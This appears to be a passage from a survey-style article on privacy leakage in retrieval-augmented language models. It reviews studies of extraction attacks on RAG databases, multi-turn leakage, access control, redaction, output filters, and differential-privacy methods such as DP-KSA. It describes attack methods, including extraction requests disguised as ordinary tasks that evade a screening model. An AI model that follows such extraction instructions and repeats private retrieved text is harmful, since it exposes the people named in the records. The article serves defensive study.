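Much private information has no standard format. A pattern search may find nothing in an email about a colleague's divorce, and whether the email is private depends on who wrote it and who is reading it. Huang and colleagues therefore tried replacing the whole private database with Wikipedia text. The private model then reproduced 561 texts instead of 656, but its perplexity rose to 21.46, which is worse than with no database.

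One combination cut the number of reconstructed texts to 54. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but the combination's perplexity of 31.57 was worse than that of the public model alone (30.28), which leaked nothing. A more useful combination reduced reconstructions by 24%, to 498, with a perplexity of 21.43. The researchers call these improvements modest.

### Both leaks in a RAG system

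In RAG, the prompt contains the retrieved passage, so the model can repeat it word for word. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good and The Bad* that attackers could extract private text from the databases of RAG systems, but that retrieval reduced leakage of the model's training data. With a database of Wikipedia articles, one attack extracted 2 private email addresses, down from 245, and another produced 70 successful reconstructions, down from 213.

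These tests each used a single question and answer. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tested whether the protection lasts through a conversation. They used three models whose training data included the Enron emails, and a database of 200,000 Wikipedia passages that contained none of the email addresses or phone numbers they were looking for. They counted an address or number as leaked only if it was absent from everything the model had received by then, so it could not have been copied from the prompt. Without this rule, 29 to 53% of the matches in their main experiment would have been false alarms.

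The table shows the average number of items leaked in a ten-message conversation. "Full history" means the model received the earlier messages with each new one, as most chatbots do.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, full history | Retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
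| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leakage by 74 to 83% when the software cleared the conversation history after each message, but by only 26 to 38% when it kept the full history. Keeping only the previous exchange led to about as much leakage as keeping the full history. Clearing everything would make a chatbot much less useful, because it couldn't answer follow-up questions.

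Khaderi and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. With the history cleared, the random passages produced 91 to 99.5% of the reduction, so almost any extra text seems to disrupt recall of memorised text. With the full history, they produced 47 to 78% of it, but these results were too noisy to separate the effect of the passages' content from that of their length. An operator shouldn't rely on retrieval to protect training data if random text works about as well.

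The three models are old and small, and were not trained as chatbots. Some matches may also be lucky guesses, since most of the leaked addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com. Even among addresses that the model could not have built from names in the conversation or in its own reply, the full history increased leakage by a factor of 3.6 to 4.4 with retrieval on.

### How much newer models copy from the database

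In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG. They found that private text can leak from several places, including the stored collection, the retrieved passages and users' prompts. Few of the papers stated exactly which leak their defence was meant to stop, and many of the proposed defences were not yet mature.

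In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much text newer models copy from the database. They ran six published attacks on RAG systems with four databases, allowing each attack 200 queries. The table shows the result of the most effective attack in each case. The percentages are shares of the most text that 200 queries could have extracted, not of the whole database. For example, if each query returned five passages, 100% would mean 1,000 different passages.

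| Model | Enron emails | Medical texts | Scientific texts | Financial texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.3% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 43.8% | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| o4-mini | 73.7% | 60.5% | 52.1% | 65.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.2% | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 65.3% | 39.0% | 41.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.4% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 57.5% |

These rates are high, but they come from systems without any of the defences described below, and from the most successful of six attacks. An attack that worked well on one model often failed on another. The most successful attack on Gemini-3-flash with the Enron emails extracted 88.3%, while the same attack on DeepSeek-V3 extracted only 6.8%. A real attacker might not know which attack to choose, but could try several.

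For a given attack and database, the retriever returned a similar variety of passages whichever model wrote the answers. The models differed mainly in how readily they repeated those passages. Models that scored higher on an instruction-following benchmark also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). This is weak evidence because few models were tested, but it makes sense, since the attack is an instruction that the model ought to refuse.

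Zhang and colleagues also found that systems whose answers kept closer to the retrieved text leaked more of it. Summarising the passages before the model received them greatly reduced leakage, but the answers followed the sources less closely. Operators usually want a model to stay close to its sources because that makes answers easier to check.

### Leaving private text out

The most reliable defence is to leave private text out of the database. An assistant that answers questions about a company's holiday policy needs the staff handbook but not employees' leave records. This is harder when the system depends on private records to be useful, as with a clinic's notes.

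One alternative is to fill the database with synthetic text, which a model writes to keep the useful content of the originals without the personal details. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes replacing the private database entirely with such text. However, the model that writes the synthetic text has to read the originals and may copy from them. Synthetic text also makes answers harder to check, because a citation would lead to a document that does not describe a real patient or event.

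### Access rules before retrieval

Most organisations have rules about who may open which files. A RAG system can break these rules if its retriever searches everyone's files for every user. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, argues that retrieval should depend on the user's identity, role and purpose as well as the document's relevance.

The system should check the user's permissions during the search. Many systems retrieve the most relevant passages first and then discard those the user isn't allowed to see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, cites a test by Namboothiri in which this method still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. It also cites work by Budigi and Sirigiri, who had the database check permissions on each entry. This reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. The two starting rates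 differ so much that the tests must have measured quite different situations, so neither is a good estimate for another system. But searching only permitted documents has a clear advantage, because the model doesn't receive unauthorised passages and so can't repeat them.

Defences that rely on permissions work only if the permissions are correct. The survey reports that some defences remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10% of the documents' labels. In another system, a confidentiality filter caught only 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

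Letting a language model decide who may see each document is riskier still. *ARBITER* (2025) tests this with an invented set of roles and reports 85% accuracy, so about one decision in seven was wrong. The paper acknowledges that this isn't good enough for real use. A language model could still help label documents in advance if a person checks the labels, but ordinary database software should enforce them.

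Checking only the permissions of the person who asks a question can leak private text when several people share a conversation. Suppose a manager and a new employee are in a chat with an assistant, and the manager asks about the team's salaries. The manager is allowed to see the salary file, but the employee would see the answer too. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the software should check the permissions of everyone in the conversation. It also argues that the restrictions on a file should apply to any model trained on it.

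If a model is trained on private files, only people with permission to read all of them should use it, because nobody can switch off part of the weights for one user. Retrieval has a privacy advantage here, because a database can give each user access to different documents. The experiments on Enron emails don't measure this advantage, because they gave every attacker access to the same database.

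Access rules don't prevent an authorised user from receiving more private information than they need. For example, a nurse with permission to open a patient's file may ask about an allergy, and the assistant may include the patient's psychiatric history in its answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary permissions have little control over what a model writes once it has the text. It recommends filtering names and other details again before the passage enters the prompt.

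### Redaction and output checks

Redaction removes private details but keeps the rest of the document. The operator can redact text before indexing it, which protects every later stage, or after retrieval, when the software can identify the user. Bodea and colleagues explain that redacting too early can prevent the retriever from finding the right passage. For example, if a doctor asks about a patient by name, the search needs the name, but a trainee reading the same case may not need to see it.

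Removing names often isn't enough to hide a person's identity. A note about "the mayor's daughter, who broke her leg at the school ski race" contains no name, phone number or address, but many people in town would recognise her. Removing every identifying detail could leave nothing useful in the text.

An operator can also check requests and answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model that screens each request for attempts to extract the database, and a filter that blocks any answer too similar to the retrieved text. They used DeepSeek-V3 with the financial texts. Without screening, the six attacks leaked between 7% and 58%; screening requests reduced this to 2% or less. But when the researchers disguised the requests as ordinary tasks, up to 59.6% leaked. Adding the answer filter lowered the highest rate to 30.0%.

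The first result alone would have made the defence look almost perfect. Developers should test their defences against attackers who know about the defences and can adapt to them.

A filter that blocks answers whose wording matches text in the database misses private facts stated in new words. It might also block useful answers, such as a quotation for someone who asks for the exact text of a contract clause. If the filter is strict enough to stop all copying, readers will find it harder to compare an answer with its source.

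### Differential privacy

These defences depend on someone recognising what is private or anticipating how an attacker will ask for it. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single document can affect the output, whatever the document contains.

Suppose D and D′ are two databases that differ in only one document, and M is the system that produces an answer. For any set of possible answers S, differential privacy requires that

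Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability of getting an answer in S from the first database. It can be at most e^ε times the probability with the second database, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

For example, suppose S is the set of all answers that mention a particular patient's illness, and that without her file the system gives such an answer 0.1% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, adding her file can raise this to at most 0.28%. With ε = 3, the limit is about 2%. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so a system can count as differentially private even if adding her file raises the probability to almost 100%.

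In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe DP-KSA, a method designed for questions with short answers. The retriever finds the 80 most relevant documents, and the model answers the question once with each document. The software then counts how many answers contain each word. If the question is who lives in the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, "Imperial" and "Family" should appear in many of the answers.

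Since each document affects only one answer, changing a document can change any word's count by at most one. The software checks for a large gap between the counts of the most common words and the rest. If the gap is greater than two, no single document could have changed which words are at the top. The software adds random noise to this test because an exact result could reveal something about a document. If the test succeeds, the model receives the question and the common words, and writes the final answer without the documents. If the test fails, the model answers from its weights alone.

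### What the guarantee costs

Tang, Wang and colleagues tested DP-KSA on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, using Wikipedia as a stand-in for a private database. They scored the model's answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.67 without retrieval, 22.55 with DP-KSA at ε = 2, and 25.18 at ε = 8. On TriviaQA, it scored 55.12 without retrieval and 56.92 with DP-KSA at ε = 5. At ε = 1 on Natural Questions, results with DP-KSA were about the same as without retrieval, or worse.

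These gains are small, and with only 100 questions some could be due to chance. Larger models did better, and with ε = 3 a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly matched ordinary RAG. But ordinary RAG received only two documents in these tests, while DP-KSA drew on 80, so the comparison favours the private method. DP-KSA also needs 81 model runs per question. Its usefulness is limited when exact wording matters, since a few common words would be little help to a lawyer who needs the terms of a contract.

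The guarantee also has limits that the scores don't show:

- It protects documents, not people. If 20 documents concern the same patient, the combined limit for all of them is 20 times ε. A secret that appears in many documents could easily become one of the common words.
- The value of δ matters in a large database. A system that published each document in full with a probability of 0.0001 would satisfy the definition, and with Wikipedia's 21 million passages it would publish about 2,100 of them. DP-KSA doesn't do this, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.
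- It does not cover the weights. Tang, Wang and colleagues assume that the model's training data is public.

Each further answer also uses up some of the protection. *Private-RAG* (2025) warns that repeatedly applying a method designed for single questions quickly exceeds any reasonable limit. It proposes giving each document its own privacy budget. A question uses a document's budget only if the document is relevant to it, and the system stops using the document when its budget runs out. *ScoreShield* (2026) describes results in which such a system answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10.

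A busy assistant could use up its documents' privacy budgets in a morning, and the documents that people need most would become unavailable first. *From One Query to Many* (2026) says that researchers have moved from protecting single answers to protecting whole services, but that their reporting of privacy budgets has not kept up. An operator who advertises a value of ε should therefore say how many questions it covers.

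Another approach is to use differential privacy once, to create a synthetic database. The system could then answer any number of questions from it without further loss of privacy, although the synthetic text has the drawbacks already described.

### A cheaper defence without a guarantee

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) argue in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* that stopping current attacks may not require formal guarantees. They multiply all the embeddings by the same table of random numbers. The embeddings of similar texts stay roughly similar, but the retriever may choose a different passage from the one the attacker wanted.

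In a test of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with Enron emails and GPT-2, 217 identifiers leaked without protection, and perplexity was 1.58. With random projection, 3 leaked and perplexity was 2.05. With an existing differentially private method, none leaked at ε = 10, where perplexity was 3.61, and 9 leaked at ε = 20, where perplexity was 1.62. Random projection was therefore a reasonable compromise between leakage and perplexity in this test.

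There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The stored text doesn't change, so any passage the retriever returns still enters the prompt in full. On a collection of human rights cases, a small Llama model scored 32.8% for leakage with no database, but only 2.3% with a protected one. Protecting a database can't explain why leakage was lower than with no database, so the measure probably includes something other than copying. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on this method for medical records.

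### Why privacy conflicts with attribution

A faithful citation names a document that influenced the answer, and differential privacy limits that influence. Context ablation measures a passage's influence by comparing the log probability of an answer with and without the passage. Differential privacy limits almost the same quantity. If δ is zero, deleting any document from the database can change the log probability by at most ε. At ε = 1, a single document could raise the probability of an answer from 20% to at most about 54%. A document that supplied the only evidence for an answer would usually need to have a larger effect than that.

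The conflict is worse if the answer includes the citation. Suppose S is the set of answers that cite a particular document. A system that cites only documents in its database can't produce such an answer when the document is absent, so the probability on the right side of the definition is zero. The probability of citing the document when it is present can then be at most δ. With the δ of 0.0001 that Tang, Wang and colleagues used, the system could cite any given document with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whatever the value of ε.

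A system can't both provide this guarantee to its users and show them exact sources. It could give a vaguer citation, such as "many documents in the personnel policy collection support this", but a reader couldn't open that and check it.

The conflict is less severe inside the organisation. DP-KSA's guarantee applies to someone who sees only the final answers. An auditor with access to the system could look at the 80 separate answers and find which documents led to a particular word. So the operator can keep a detailed record without breaking the guarantee to outside users, as long as they cannot see it.

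### Who may see the sources

Many RAG systems show the retrieved passages next to the answer so that users can check it. If a passage is private, this discloses it even when the model's answer doesn't. A title alone can reveal private information, as with "Termination letter, J. Smith". So can a message telling the user that they lack permission to see three documents about a planned merger.

Simply learning that a document is in the database may be harmful. If the database belongs to an addiction clinic, anyone who confirms that it contains a person's file learns that the person is a patient. Yao and colleagues ran an attack that tests whether a known record is in the database. Against unprotected systems, its success rate was 28% for Enron emails and 99.6% for the human rights cases.

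Logs can also expose private text to the people who read them. A complete record of a kNN-LM or RAG answer contains private text from the database, and the user's question may be private too. An employee who asks how to report a manager for harassment wouldn't want that manager to read the log. AGL-1 lists the minimum a log should contain: the query, the identity of the user or software agent, the access decision and the reason for it, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. This list doesn't include the retrieved passages, so an employee reviewing access decisions doesn't need to read anyone's medical notes. Replaying an answer would still require the full prompt, which the operator could store separately under stricter rules.

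A sensible division would give each person only what their task requires.

| Person | What they need to see | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| User | The answer, and passages they already have permission to open | Titles, scores and counts for all other documents |
| Owner of a document | When and how the system used that document | Other people's documents and the names of users |
| Auditor inside the organisation | Identifiers, versions and access decisions, with full prompts when investigating a particular case | Routine access to all stored prompts |
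| Person described in a document | Their own data, including copies in prompts and answers | Other people's data in the same records |
| Outside researcher | Test results, and a synthetic database for repeating the tests | The private database and its logs |

Outside researchers are in the weakest position under this arrangement. They could measure how often the model copies from the synthetic database or cites the wrong passage, but they couldn't confirm that a particular answer came from a particular private document. A court or regulator that needed to confirm this would have to appoint someone with permission to read the original records.
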